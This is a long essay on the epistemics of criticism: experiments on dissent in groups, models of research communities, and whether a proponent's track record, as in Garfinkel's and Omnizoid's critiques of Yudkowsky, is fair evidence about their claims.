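Research communities rarely tell members what to argue, but they do set norms about whether members may criticise one another. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested one such norm in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*. Alex Osborn's rules for brainstorming, from the 1950s, forbid participants to criticise ideas, on the theory that people who fear judgment keep their ideas to themselves. The researchers compared this rule with one that encouraged criticism.

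At Berkeley, the researchers sorted 260 women into 52 groups of five. One member wrote down the ideas while the other four spent 20 minutes thinking of ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. Some groups received no further instructions. Others heard that most studies advise against criticism, and that they should not criticise anyone's ideas. The rest heard that most studies advise people to debate and even criticise each other's ideas. Afterwards, each person privately wrote down any ideas they had held back and any new ones. The researchers repeated the experiment in Paris, in French, with 39 groups of students, mostly women.

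| Average number of ideas | No further instructions | "Do not criticise" | "Debate and criticise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per group, United States | 19.8 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| Per group, France | 15.5 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Per person, both countries, including private ideas | 5.8 | 6.9 | 7.4 |

Groups told to criticise produced about 25% more ideas than uninstructed groups in the United States and 35% more in France. The American difference is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large for social psychology. If criticism silenced people as badly as Osborn feared, the groups told to criticise should have produced fewer ideas than the uninstructed ones.

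The difference between debate and the ban on criticism was much smaller. In the American groups it was about one idea in 24, well within what chance would produce, and the French difference was not significant either. Debate was significantly better than the ban only on the per-person total for both countries together (p < .04). Even that result overstates the evidence, because each person's total included a quarter of their group's list, so the test treated the four speakers in a group as independent observations when much of their score was the same number. These results suggest that inviting criticism did not reduce the flow of ideas, and may have helped a little more than banning it.

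The outcome was also a count of ideas, and no one judged whether the extra ones would have eased traffic. The recorders wrote down ideas but not objections, so it isn't known how much criticism there was in the groups told to criticise. The participants were students whose reputations didn't depend on their ideas about bus lanes, whereas the writers who complain about comments on LessWrong have put their names to weeks of work.

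The result is compatible with the devil's advocate experiments, even though an experimenter asked for the disagreement in both cases. Here the instruction only gave people permission to voice objections they already had, and didn't assign anyone a view to defend. Nemeth and colleagues suggest that permission keeps criticism from being a personal affront, and say that by debate they do not mean argument for its own sake. They also cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, in which a norm of criticism improved the quality of groups' decisions and a norm of consensus did not. The critical groups put more value on information that only some members held.

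### Disagreement among people who are all wrong

An experiment on information of that kind is the best one on dissent because its task had a right answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes. Candidate C had seven good and three bad, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. In a pretest, 87% of people who saw the whole list picked C.

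In most groups, each member saw only six of the attributes listed for each candidate, chosen so that A, B and D looked better than C. Every member knew all the good points of A, B and D but only two bad points of each, and those two differed from member to member. C's good points were also split among the members. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. No member can identify the best option alone, but the group can if its members pool what they know.

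The students memorised their sheets, stated a preference and handed the sheets back. The researchers formed groups according to those preferences, told each group that one candidate was clearly the best, and required a unanimous choice. They obtained usable recordings of 135 groups.

| Group | Chose candidate C |
|---|---|
| Every member saw all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
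| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The third row is the important one because nobody in those groups began with the right answer, so no minority could have won the others over to it. They still found C far more often than groups that began in agreement. Groups with one dissenter found C about as often as groups split three ways (44% against 43%, counting groups with and without a supporter of C).

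In the recordings, groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, and groups that agreed for 15. The groups that disagreed brought up more of the available facts (71% against 54%), returned to them more often, and were less inclined to repeat only the facts that suited their own favourite. The extra discussion brought out more of C's good points. One group that began in agreement compared preferences, found that they matched, and chose its pilot without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

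The dissenters helped by delaying the decision long enough for the others to say what they knew. This supports the case for opposition, since the benefit did not depend on their being right or arguing well.

The central comparison is fragile, though. For 2 of 28 against 12 of 46, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report p = .044, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred. If one more of the groups that began in agreement had picked C, the figure would have risen to about .11. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about .065 for the actual numbers. The researchers also could not assign people to groups entirely at random, because few students preferred C at the start. The evidence that groups benefit from having a member who favours the right answer is much stronger (p = .001).

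Earlier results were mixed. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who invented the task in 1985, expected conflict to help, but 12% of the groups meant to disagree chose correctly, against 24% of the groups meant to agree. However, they had tried to create disagreement by handing out conflicting information, and the intended mixture of opinions arose in at most 15 of 57 groups. In a 2002 study by some of the researchers who ran the pilot experiment, half of the groups with three different preferences succeeded, and almost none of the others did. But there were only three options, so every one of those successful groups could have had a member who preferred the right answer from the start. The 2006 experiment added a fourth candidate to rule out that explanation.

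The evidence for the effect of dissent among people who are all wrong comes mostly from one study of German students, with a borderline p-value. The effect is more believable than the p-value alone suggests, because the proposed mechanism is a difference in what the groups discussed, and those differences were large and consistent. The task resembles research in that scientists often hold different pieces of the evidence, but the groups in the study were told they already had all the facts they needed, and research fields are not.

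### When a field agrees too soon

A research field that settles on the wrong method may stop collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to show how this can happen even when researchers make no errors of reasoning.

Four medical researchers, A to D, are choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate everybody knows, and a new one. Each assigns a probability to the new treatment being better, and works on whichever treatment they think is better. Suppose the new one is better, but C and D, the only two who test it, both get slightly discouraging results. Everyone agrees that such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each result therefore multiplies the odds that the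 new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and together they multiply the odds by four ninths.

| Researcher | Starting probability that the new treatment is better | Works on | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | old | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.46 | 0.56 |

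D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Multiplying by four ninths gives 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. After the four share their results, they all think the old treatment is probably better, so they all work on it. Further work on the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never change their minds, and the field loses the better treatment for good. The chance of two discouraging results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The survival formula used f for the chance that critics sink a true claim, and here that happens even though the evidence is honest and the arithmetic is correct.

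If D had not heard about C's result, D would still have been 56% confident and would have run another trial. Complete isolation would not solve the problem, because D gives up once discouraging results outnumber encouraging ones by two, and D has a (0.4/0.6)², or 44%, chance of eventually reaching that point alone. It helps if news travels slowly, so that news of a run of bad luck does not reach everyone at once.

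Zollman tested this by simulating larger groups, 10,000 times for each arrangement. In a ring, where each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours, the group found the better treatment more often than when everyone saw all the results, but it took much longer. Zollman then tried every network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability.

Medicine has at least one case that looks like the model. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and worked on acid. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, by all reports successfully,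 but could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing their role in ulcers. Such a case is easy to pick with hindsight, and there is no comparable list of stubborn doctors who were wrong.

#### How far the result holds

Other philosophers took Zollman's simulations as a reason to think that scientists may do better by hearing less from each other. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran them with different settings and found that this holds only when the problem is very hard. In Zollman's runs, the better treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%. Raising 50.1% to 51% cut the ring's advantage in a group of six to about two percentage points, and at 53% the advantage was effectively gone. It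 also shrank as groups grew or collected more data per round. With 100 researchers, a fully connected community found the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it but needed 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues therefore call reducing communication a robustly poor recommendation. Nobody can know in advance whether a field's problem is hard enough for less communication to help, because the difference between the theories is what the field is trying to find out. Zollman's finding that a field does better if its members disagree for a while before they settle does survive their changes. Disagreement can also last too long. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models researchers who also like to act as their neighbours do, and some of the modelled communities split into stable camps and never agree.

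Experiments with people give this some support. Zollman lists several in which volunteers in artificial networks searched for good solutions to a problem, and reports that limiting what they saw of each other's work sometimes improved the group's results by making the search more varied.

The dissenters in these models never argue with anyone. They help by continuing to test the unpopular option, which is different from how Nemeth's dissenters help, and the models give no direct support to open attack. They also give critics a reason for caution, because a discouraging result that reaches the whole field at once leads it to abandon the better treatment.

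Rosenstock and colleagues' preferred remedy is for researchers to spend some of their time on options they think are worse. But each researcher who does this gives up time on the option they think is better, while everyone shares the benefit, so a field will tend to explore too little. A researcher who sincerely believes in the unpopular treatment has no such conflict, because they think working on it is the best use of their time. A devil's advocate has no reason to keep testing it after the meeting ends.

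## When a proponent's record is evidence about the idea

Opposition and dissent mostly help people who can follow the arguments, and nobody can follow more than a small share of the arguments that matter to them. A student deciding whether to work on pandemics or on AI will read some of the case for each and take the rest on trust. Such readers will defer to somebody whatever a forum's rules are, and their beliefs will depend on whom they pick. The central argument for criticising proponents as well as their claims is that people who rely on someone's judgment need to know how good it has been.

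### What a source's word is worth

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) imagines a layperson who has to choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other, without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, each one's credentials and ratings, each one's interests or biases, and how often each has been right before. He thinks the last kind may be the best.

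Suppose a source is right with frequency r, so they assert a claim with probability r if it is true and 1 − r if it is false. Hearing the assertion then multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). A reader who starts with a probability of 0.3 has odds of 3 to 7. If r is 0.9, the multiplier is 9, the odds become 27 to 7, and the probability rises to 0.79. If r is 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5, the odds become 4.5 to 7, and the probability rises to 0.39.

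| How often the source is right (r) | Reader who started at 0.3 | Reader who started at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

If you thought a source's r was 0.9 and then learn that it is 0.6, your probability that the claim is true should fall from 0.79 to 0.39, although you have learned nothing new about the claim itself. That divides the odds by six, while the objection in the earlier forum example divided them by only three. For a reader who defers, a fact about the author can therefore matter more than an objection to the claim. As the last column shows, even a very reliable source should leave you doubtful about something you had good reason to think absurd.

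A single r doesn't show whether a source's errors are mostly missed dangers or false alarms. If someone warns of 90% of real catastrophes and 60% of imaginary ones, the multiplier for their warnings is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Their warning therefore counts for no more than the word of a source with an r of 0.6, even though they miss only 10% of real catastrophes. Anyone deciding how much to worry needs to know the false-alarm rate.

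The calculation also assumes that r is above 0.5 and fairly stable. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that it is above 0.5, citing evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance. If that is true for some uncertain question, readers should not defer to anyone about it, and one person's past errors are no special reason to distrust them. But astronomers and car mechanics are plainly more reliable than novices or chance in their own fields.

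A proponent's past claims are usually about a different subject, so it matters whether their reliability is stable across subjects. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) proposes, half in jest, that anyone who wants to know which economists to believe should find those who believed, when it was still a fringe view, that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture. This should work if people who reason well do so on every subject. But a record in a neighbouring field is weaker evidence than one on the same kind of question.

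### When the argument makes the author irrelevant

Yudkowsky's December 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* defends the opposing principle, that an author's reliability stops mattering once you have their argument. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and you believe the geologist. Then both produce full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. The geologist now has at best a minor advantage.

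One piece of evidence screens off another if it makes the other uninformative. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, it is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Similarly, a true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. If that is the only route from the truth to the expert's belief, then

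P(claim is true | argument, expert believes it) = P(claim is true | argument)

This holds exactly for a reader who has all the evidence that persuaded the expert and can judge it equally well. That reader no longer needs the 0.79 or the 0.39. Davis's mistaken claim about normed spaces was a case like this.

Most readers meet neither condition. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the arguments people publish are often only a small part of what convinced them. Someone could follow every step of Ranga Dias's superconductivity paper and still depend on Dias for the measurements. Another commenter said people are bad at judging whether they know enough to follow a technical argument, as some opponents of evolution show. Yudkowsky partly agrees, conceding that a good authority is more likely to know about evidence on the other side and that judging a step may take intuitions that come only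 with decades of experience. He would trust E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a classic book on probability, slightly more than himself on the same statement about probability, though he had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

Readers often check only part of an argument. You might confirm that a conclusion follows from a premise but have no way of testing the premise. The author's record then has no bearing on the inference, but it still determines whether the probability you give the premise rises from 0.3 to 0.79 or only to 0.39. So the principle gives specialists who have read a proof a good reason to ignore its author's reputation, but no reason to keep that reputation from people who haven't read the proof or couldn't.

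Goldman suggests that a layperson can also learn from watching a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more, even if the layperson can't judge the rebuttals. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that well-prepared debaters will look better than genuine experts unless the experts are good debaters too, and that this is partly why disputes about climate change persist. If so, public opposition is much more useful to onlookers who understand the subject than to those who don't. Onlookers who don't understand it then have even more reason to look at the experts' records.

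### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, compiled such a record for Yudkowsky in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay arguing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel noticed that the essay caused a big reaction although it contained no substantial new arguments, and inferred that many readers were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky held this view.

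He argued that people estimating the risk from AI should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and acknowledged that Yudkowsky does not ask people to defer to him. He called the risk extremely serious and put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, but he thought excessive alarm was leading people to neglect other dangers, making them anxious and damaging the community's reputation.

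He also worried about "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring. Goldman had worked out how much such agreement should change a reader's confidence. Three independent sources, each with an r of 0.6, would raise it from 0.3 to 0.59. If the second and third believe whatever the first believes, it should rise only to 0.39, no matter how many more followers there are. A newcomer who meets ten worried people may be hearing one person's opinion ten times, in which case that person's reliability matters a great deal.

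Garfinkel gave six examples.

| Garfinkel's example | Can a layperson check it? |
|---|---|
| Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default | Yes, it did not happen |
| In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Yes, it did not happen |
| In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to build an AI that would improve itself and abruptly transform the economy | Partly, since progress so far has used enormous computing power |
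| He treated the arguments for AI risk of the early 2010s as close to decisive | No, that requires judging the arguments |
| In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about AI from a theorem on rational preferences | No, specialists disagree about what they imply |
| He has not publicly taken these mistakes into account | Only by reading a great deal of his work |

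The second column uses a distinction from Goldman. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Laypeople can therefore test an expert's record if the expert made predictions that later became easy to check.

Levy is still pessimistic. He thinks criteria like Goldman's only help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so they do little for those who start by trusting the wrong people. He seems right about the examples that depend on the quality of an argument, since a reader who accepts that the coherence arguments fail has deferred to Garfinkel instead of Yudkowsky. The two clear misses don't have this problem, but they are the oldest examples. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time of the first and only a little older at the second.

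Garfinkel thinks the early failed predictions still count because the nanotechnology prediction closely resembles the current one about AI, and because very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. One commenter compared the prediction to a dumb school essay, but Garfinkel reasonably rejected this, since Yudkowsky spent years of his working life on the prediction.

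#### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in their heading, warned that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%. In a long comment after the discussion, he said that the post's main conclusion was "importantly under-supported". He had cited two reasons to trust Yudkowsky, who had thought about the subject for a long time and developed many of the original arguments, but had hardly tried to weigh them against Yudkowsky's mixed record. He wished that he had either defended the conclusion properly or offered the post as some evidence about reliability. He might also have dropped the coherence example, after others showed him a more favourable reading of it.

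He also explained that the examples came from reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history. That reading gave him the impression that some dramatic and overconfident prediction had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He had meant to argue this, but realised that he could not show these were the main predictions, and that the ones that came to mind were quite possibly a biased sample. He didn't want to spend the time on a thorough accounting, so he dropped the claim and added caveats.

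Garfinkel stood by his other claims, which were that deference to Yudkowsky shapes many people's views, that a community should publicly discuss the records of its influential thinkers, and that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

### The price of originality

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that too many people leaned on Yudkowsky's views but voted the post down. Ngo thought it plainly false that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than other informed people. He argued that people with cleaner records mostly owed them to never having made big claims, often because they could not have come up with the important early ideas. In a new field, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He advised readers to allow for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but to follow the general direction of his views more than almost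 anyone else's. On this account, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine.

Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker is not necessarily an unusually good judge of probabilities. The community already took AI risk seriously, so the remaining question was whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. He added that pioneers may be attached to their theories, and that people are sometimes early because they are too confident before the evidence is in. Being the first to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory does not make someone the best judge of whether it did.

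Rohin Shah, a fellow researcher, pressed Ngo on whether the exact figures matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one case in 10,000, whereas at 50% it helps in half. Ngo replied that readers should give each coherent worldview a share of their resources, to be spent on whatever is most important according to that worldview, rather than borrow probabilities one question at a time. Shah pointed out that the size of the share then matters, since cutting it from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources. Yudkowsky's record is some evidence about how big his share should be.

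Ngo advises discounting someone's confidence while continuing to listen to them, and some arithmetic shows why this can make sense. One form of the Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is 1 minus the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 90% to each of 100 claims, and 70 come true. The forecaster's average score is 0.75, the same as answering 50% every time. A reader who treats each "90%" as 70% will score 0.79. But to make that correction, the reader has to know that about 70 in 100 of the claims come true, and six known failures aren't enough to show that.

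Ngo also worried that judging people by their public mistakes rewards those who say little or repeat the average opinion. Readers would then defer to people who were themselves deferring, and people doing original work would lose influence. This is a real danger if critics count only errors, but a much smaller one if they also count what a person got right before others did.

Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had set out his arguments at length, so anyone who thought them wrong could refute them, and that attacking credibility in place of arguments was "a severe epistemic transgression". Others answered that nobody has time to examine every important argument, and that it is fair to criticise a forecaster's record when the subject is forecasting. Someone else in the same thread largely accepted the complaint as a matter of proportion. They thought it would be a bad sign if, among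 the most engaged members, talk about people's reliability took up more than about a fifth as much space as argument about ideas. But they added that someone with only ten hours to spend on nanotechnology risk might well use most of them working out whom to believe.

The commenter is right that people who could assess the arguments may stop trying. But refuting Yudkowsky's arguments would not have served Garfinkel's purpose, because the readers he had in mind were moved by Yudkowsky's opinion. People also dispute whether critics should have to refute the arguments before criticising the person.

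### Chosen errors and fair samples

Suppose two people have each made 200 predictions, one with an r of 0.9 and the other with an r of 0.6. The first has made about 20 errors and the second about 80. A critic who looks for six errors will find them in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the six errors are almost no evidence about r. If the critic had instead picked ten predictions at random and found six or more wrong, that would be strong evidence for the lower r, because it would happen about 17% of the time with the weaker forecaster and about once in 7,000 times with the stronger one.

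A selected list of failures can still refute the view that someone hardly ever errs, and Garfinkel said he kept meeting the idea that Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good. New members had heard of successes that admirers had also selected, so a list of failures partly corrected that bias. As in debate, how well this works depends on how well both sides search. The list would have been much stronger evidence if Garfinkel could have defended the claim he dropped. A person's work has only a few guiding predictions, and if the list had included all of them, the sample would have been complete.

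To sample fairly, the critic should choose a rule for inclusion before looking, such as taking every dated prediction in a certain body of writing or a random draw from them. The claims have to be definite enough to be proved wrong, as Popper required. The critic should note how confident the author was each time and what other informed people said about the same question, since hard questions lower anyone's score. Recent predictions and those on similar subjects should count for more. Few critics will do all this for a forum post, and Garfinkel admitted he didn't want to.

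Even a fair record can mislead if it is short. A forecaster with a 60% chance of being right on each forecast has a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, against 93% for a forecaster with a 90% chance on each. If only one forecaster in ten is of the better kind and the rest are of the weaker kind, about 62% of those who get eight or more right are weaker forecasters who got lucky.

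Huang's *Track Records* shows by simulation how this can damage a whole field. Scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each one tosses it once per round, some process the results more carelessly than others, and all of them can see exactly how well everyone has predicted so far. In one version they form their beliefs alone, and in the other they also move towards the beliefs of those with the best records. Averaged over 600 runs, the community that followed the best records was less accurate, and high standing in it was a much poorer guide to who was right.

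At first, the scientists with the best records are the ones who have been lucky. Others copy them, and soon everybody's beliefs are so similar that later tosses can't separate the careful scientists from the careless ones. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists ignored each other's records for the first 50 rounds, but only modestly when half of them chose whom to listen to at random. The problem resembles the one in Zollman's fields that settle too soon, except that here nobody stops collecting evidence. Huang mentions a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which people learn only slowly whom to trust and the results are much more optimistic.

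The scientists in Huang's result go wrong by trusting people because of early successes. Publishing later failures would, if anything, help with that, so the result isn't an argument against discussing records. But it is a reason not to treat three or four large predictions as a measurement of r, whether they suggest r is high or low.

### Attacks on the person that bear on the claim

Logic textbooks often teach that attacking a person instead of an argument is a fallacy, the *argumentum ad hominem*. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* traces the phrase back to Aristotle's idea of a proof that works only against a particular opponent, because it starts from what that opponent has conceded. John Locke still used the phrase in that sense in 1689, and textbooks began using it for personal attacks only in the late nineteenth century.

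Hitchcock, a philosopher at McMaster University, denies that personal attacks are a fallacy, because a fallacy is a mistake in reasoning and most personal attacks are either relevant or not reasoning. His example is from the Canadian parliament in 1970. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had said that a government aircraft would have to refuel in mid-Atlantic, and a Mr Hees, who had bought it for the government, said it could make the trip with stops. Trudeau answered that it would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. This joke about drinking let Trudeau avoid admitting his mistake, but nobody could take it for an argument about aircraft.

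Hitchcock's definition is strict, and a listener can end up with a false belief even when the speaker hasn't reasoned badly. For readers who defer, it's more useful to ask which attacks should change their minds. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton gives a workable test. As Scientific American summarises his view, an attack on a person is valid when the facts about the person are relevant to the conclusion. In *Ad Hominem Arguments*, Walton distinguishes direct abuse, attacks on a person's circumstances, charges of bias, "poisoning the well" and the reply that "you're just as bad", and evaluates each separately. *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem in Political Argumentation* describes the proper function of these attacks as lowering an arguer's credibility and thereby criticising the argument.

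In terms of r, an attack on a person is relevant if the reader is relying on that person's word and the attack changes how far the reader should trust it. A fair account of someone's past predictions is clearly relevant when they make another one. So is a conflict of interest, and its effect can sometimes be measured. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Suppose the nonprofit studies were all correct and the companies studied a similar mix of drugs. Then 62 of every 100 drugs deserved to pass, meaning to avoid an unfavourable conclusion, but 95 passed in the company studies. Learning that a drug had passed a company's study would raise the chance that it deserved to pass from 62% to at most 65%. The companies may have funded studies only of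 their most promising drugs, in which case this calculation overstates the bias.

Misrepresenting sources is perhaps the most relevant charge against a proponent, because readers check so few citations. Suppose careful authors misreport 2% of their sources and careless ones 20%. If you check five citations at random, you will find at least one bad one about 10% of the time with a careful author and 67% of the time with a careless one. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds that the author is careless by about seven, which is a reason to trust the unchecked citations less. A critic who searched 300 citations to find one bad one has shown much less, because even a careful author would misreport about six of them.

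Other attacks don't change r. The Scientific American article's example of poisoning the well is reminding somebody who is about to see a Tom Cruise film that he is a Scientologist, which has no bearing on his acting. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss attacks which claim that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for them to hold a view or make a criticism. Such an attack may be a fair complaint about manners or hypocrisy, but it is rarely evidence that the view is false. Hitchcock defends the hunter who, when meat-eaters call hunting cruel, asks why they eat meat. The question reasonably obliges them to explain the difference, but it doesn't show that hunting is acceptable.

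Sometimes only evidence can settle whether an attack on a proponent is relevant. Hitchcock quotes Adam Smith, who told students that the philosopher Shaftesbury was too sickly for abstract reasoning. This would have been relevant if poor health made people reason badly, but there is no good reason to believe that it does. Critics who call a proponent a crank, an amateur or a self-promoter should likewise give readers some reason to think that such people are wrong more often. Even a good reason matters only to readers who have not checked the proponent's argument themselves.

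## Whether refutation must come before judgment of the person

A critic can present an author's record unfairly even when it is good evidence. Some people think a critic must show that particular claims are wrong before saying what the errors imply about the person who made them. The central question in a 2023 dispute about Yudkowsky was whether this is a rule of sound reasoning or just good writing advice.

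In August of that year a philosophy undergraduate who writes as Omnizoid posted a long essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that Yudkowsky was often confidently and egregiously wrong. Omnizoid had been a fan two years earlier, and wanted people to keep reading Yudkowsky but stop deferring to him. The essay opened with heated accusations that Yudkowsky's views had turned out to be unreasonable on almost every subject Omnizoid knew something about, and that he had swindled many very smart people into believing implausible things. The three main examples came later in the essay, and were from the philosophy of mind, decision theory and research on animal consciousness.

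The first example concerned philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but with no inner experience. Some philosophers argue that if such beings are possible, consciousness is not physical. Yudkowsky had written that the standard term for this position was epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects. But David Chalmers, the argument's best-known defender, had commented under Yudkowsky's essay that he accepted the possibility of zombies without endorsing epiphenomenalism. A reader can check this without deciding whether zombies are possible.

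Yudkowsky replied in a comment that disputed two of Omnizoid's points. He then objected that the essay broke basic rules of epistemic conduct by opening with personal attacks it had not yet supported. He wrote that anyone who has to make personal attacks should first make the points that support them. He declined to answer the rest of the essay in detail, and thought the violation alone should have made people hesitate to upvote it. He added that his own comment and every post in the Sequences followed this rule.

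Yudkowsky also argued that because he had taken Omnizoid's points in order, their failure was evidence that the rest were no better. Taking points in order does prevent cherry-picking, but the first of the two he answered was a technical claim about the brain's energy use, which Omnizoid had quoted from someone else and admitted not understanding. An error there was weak evidence about subjects Omnizoid had studied. Yudkowsky did not answer the third section, on animals, which one reader found concrete and falsifiable despite thinking the first two weak.

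### Bulverism

Yudkowsky's older rule, that people should discuss an idea before the psychology of its believers, appears in *Inadequate Equilibria*, his 2017 book about when to trust your own judgment over that of experts. Much of the book argues against what he calls modest epistemology, roughly the view that you should hardly ever do so. In the last chapter he suggests that anxiety about status explains some of the view's appeal. He says he saved this for the end because "there's a strict order to debate". He applies the rule even to the idea that the Sun goes round the Earth.

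Yudkowsky calls judging a person before refuting their idea Bulverism. C. S. Lewis coined the word in the 1940s after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who as a small boy heard his mother dismiss his father's point about triangles by saying he only made it because he was a man. A Bulverist explains why someone holds a belief instead of showing that the belief is false. The explanation may be correct, but the belief could still be true, because people can hold true beliefs for bad reasons.

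Omnizoid's essay, by contrast, was about how often Yudkowsky is wrong. It argued at length that he was wrong in three cases and spent little time on why. Someone could accept everything in the 2017 chapter and still think Omnizoid had the right to begin with a verdict on Yudkowsky's reliability.

### Davis on stamps and Gould

Davis argued something like this in September, in the essay on author criticism discussed earlier. He agreed that refuting first is good advice, because the audience for an argument about stamp collecting wants to hear about stamps, and attacks on the other side's character tend to turn the conversation into name-calling. But Omnizoid's subject was Yudkowsky's reliability, not zombies, and authors ordinarily state a thesis before defending it. Nobody would object to an essay that declared gummed stamps better than self-adhesive ones and then gave its reasons. Davis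 saw no reason why the order should matter for claims about authors if it doesn't matter for claims about stamps. One of his examples of a real epistemic rule is that arguing for a fixed conclusion can't make it more correct, and such rules don't dictate how to arrange an essay.

Davis also had a counterexample in Yudkowsky's *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, published in November 2007. In the opening paragraph, Yudkowsky says that the reputation of Gould, a palaeontologist and popular science writer, "is mud" among evolutionary biologists, and accuses him of deliberately misrepresenting science. The argument comes afterwards. In *Full House* (1996), Gould portrayed biologists as believing that evolution tends towards greater complexity, and offered to correct them. He proposed that complexity wanders at random but cannot fall below zero, so the most complex organisms grow more complex over time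 even though evolution has no preferred direction.

Yudkowsky replied that George Williams had already refuted the belief in progress in 1966. Copying errors damage genes in every generation, and natural selection can remove only so many of these errors, which limits how much genetic information a species can maintain. Biologists accepted this, yet Gould wrote as though they had not. Yudkowsky quoted John Maynard Smith, an eminent evolutionary biologist, who thought Gould was giving the public a largely false picture of evolutionary theory.

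Davis noted that both pieces tell readers to distrust a popular author because he is wrong and also misreports what the experts think. If anything, Omnizoid had supported the charge more fully, with three cases to Yudkowsky's one. Davis allowed that Yudkowsky might have changed his mind in fifteen years, or might not count his post on Gould as one of the Sequences, since a later collection left it out. Yudkowsky could have written a piece called "Evolutionary Complexity Is Not a Random Walk" and discussed Gould's character only at the end. But he wanted to warn people against trusting Gould at all, and that title would have hidden the warning.

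### Max H's defence of the rule

Four days later, Max H (2023) offered an answer to Davis's question in *Actually, "personal attacks after object-level arguments" is a pretty good rule*. More people read the beginning of an essay than the end, so if the attacks come first, some readers will see them without the supporting arguments. Those readers' impression of the person will probably shift even if they aren't consciously convinced. Max H had no experimental evidence for this but would have bet on it.

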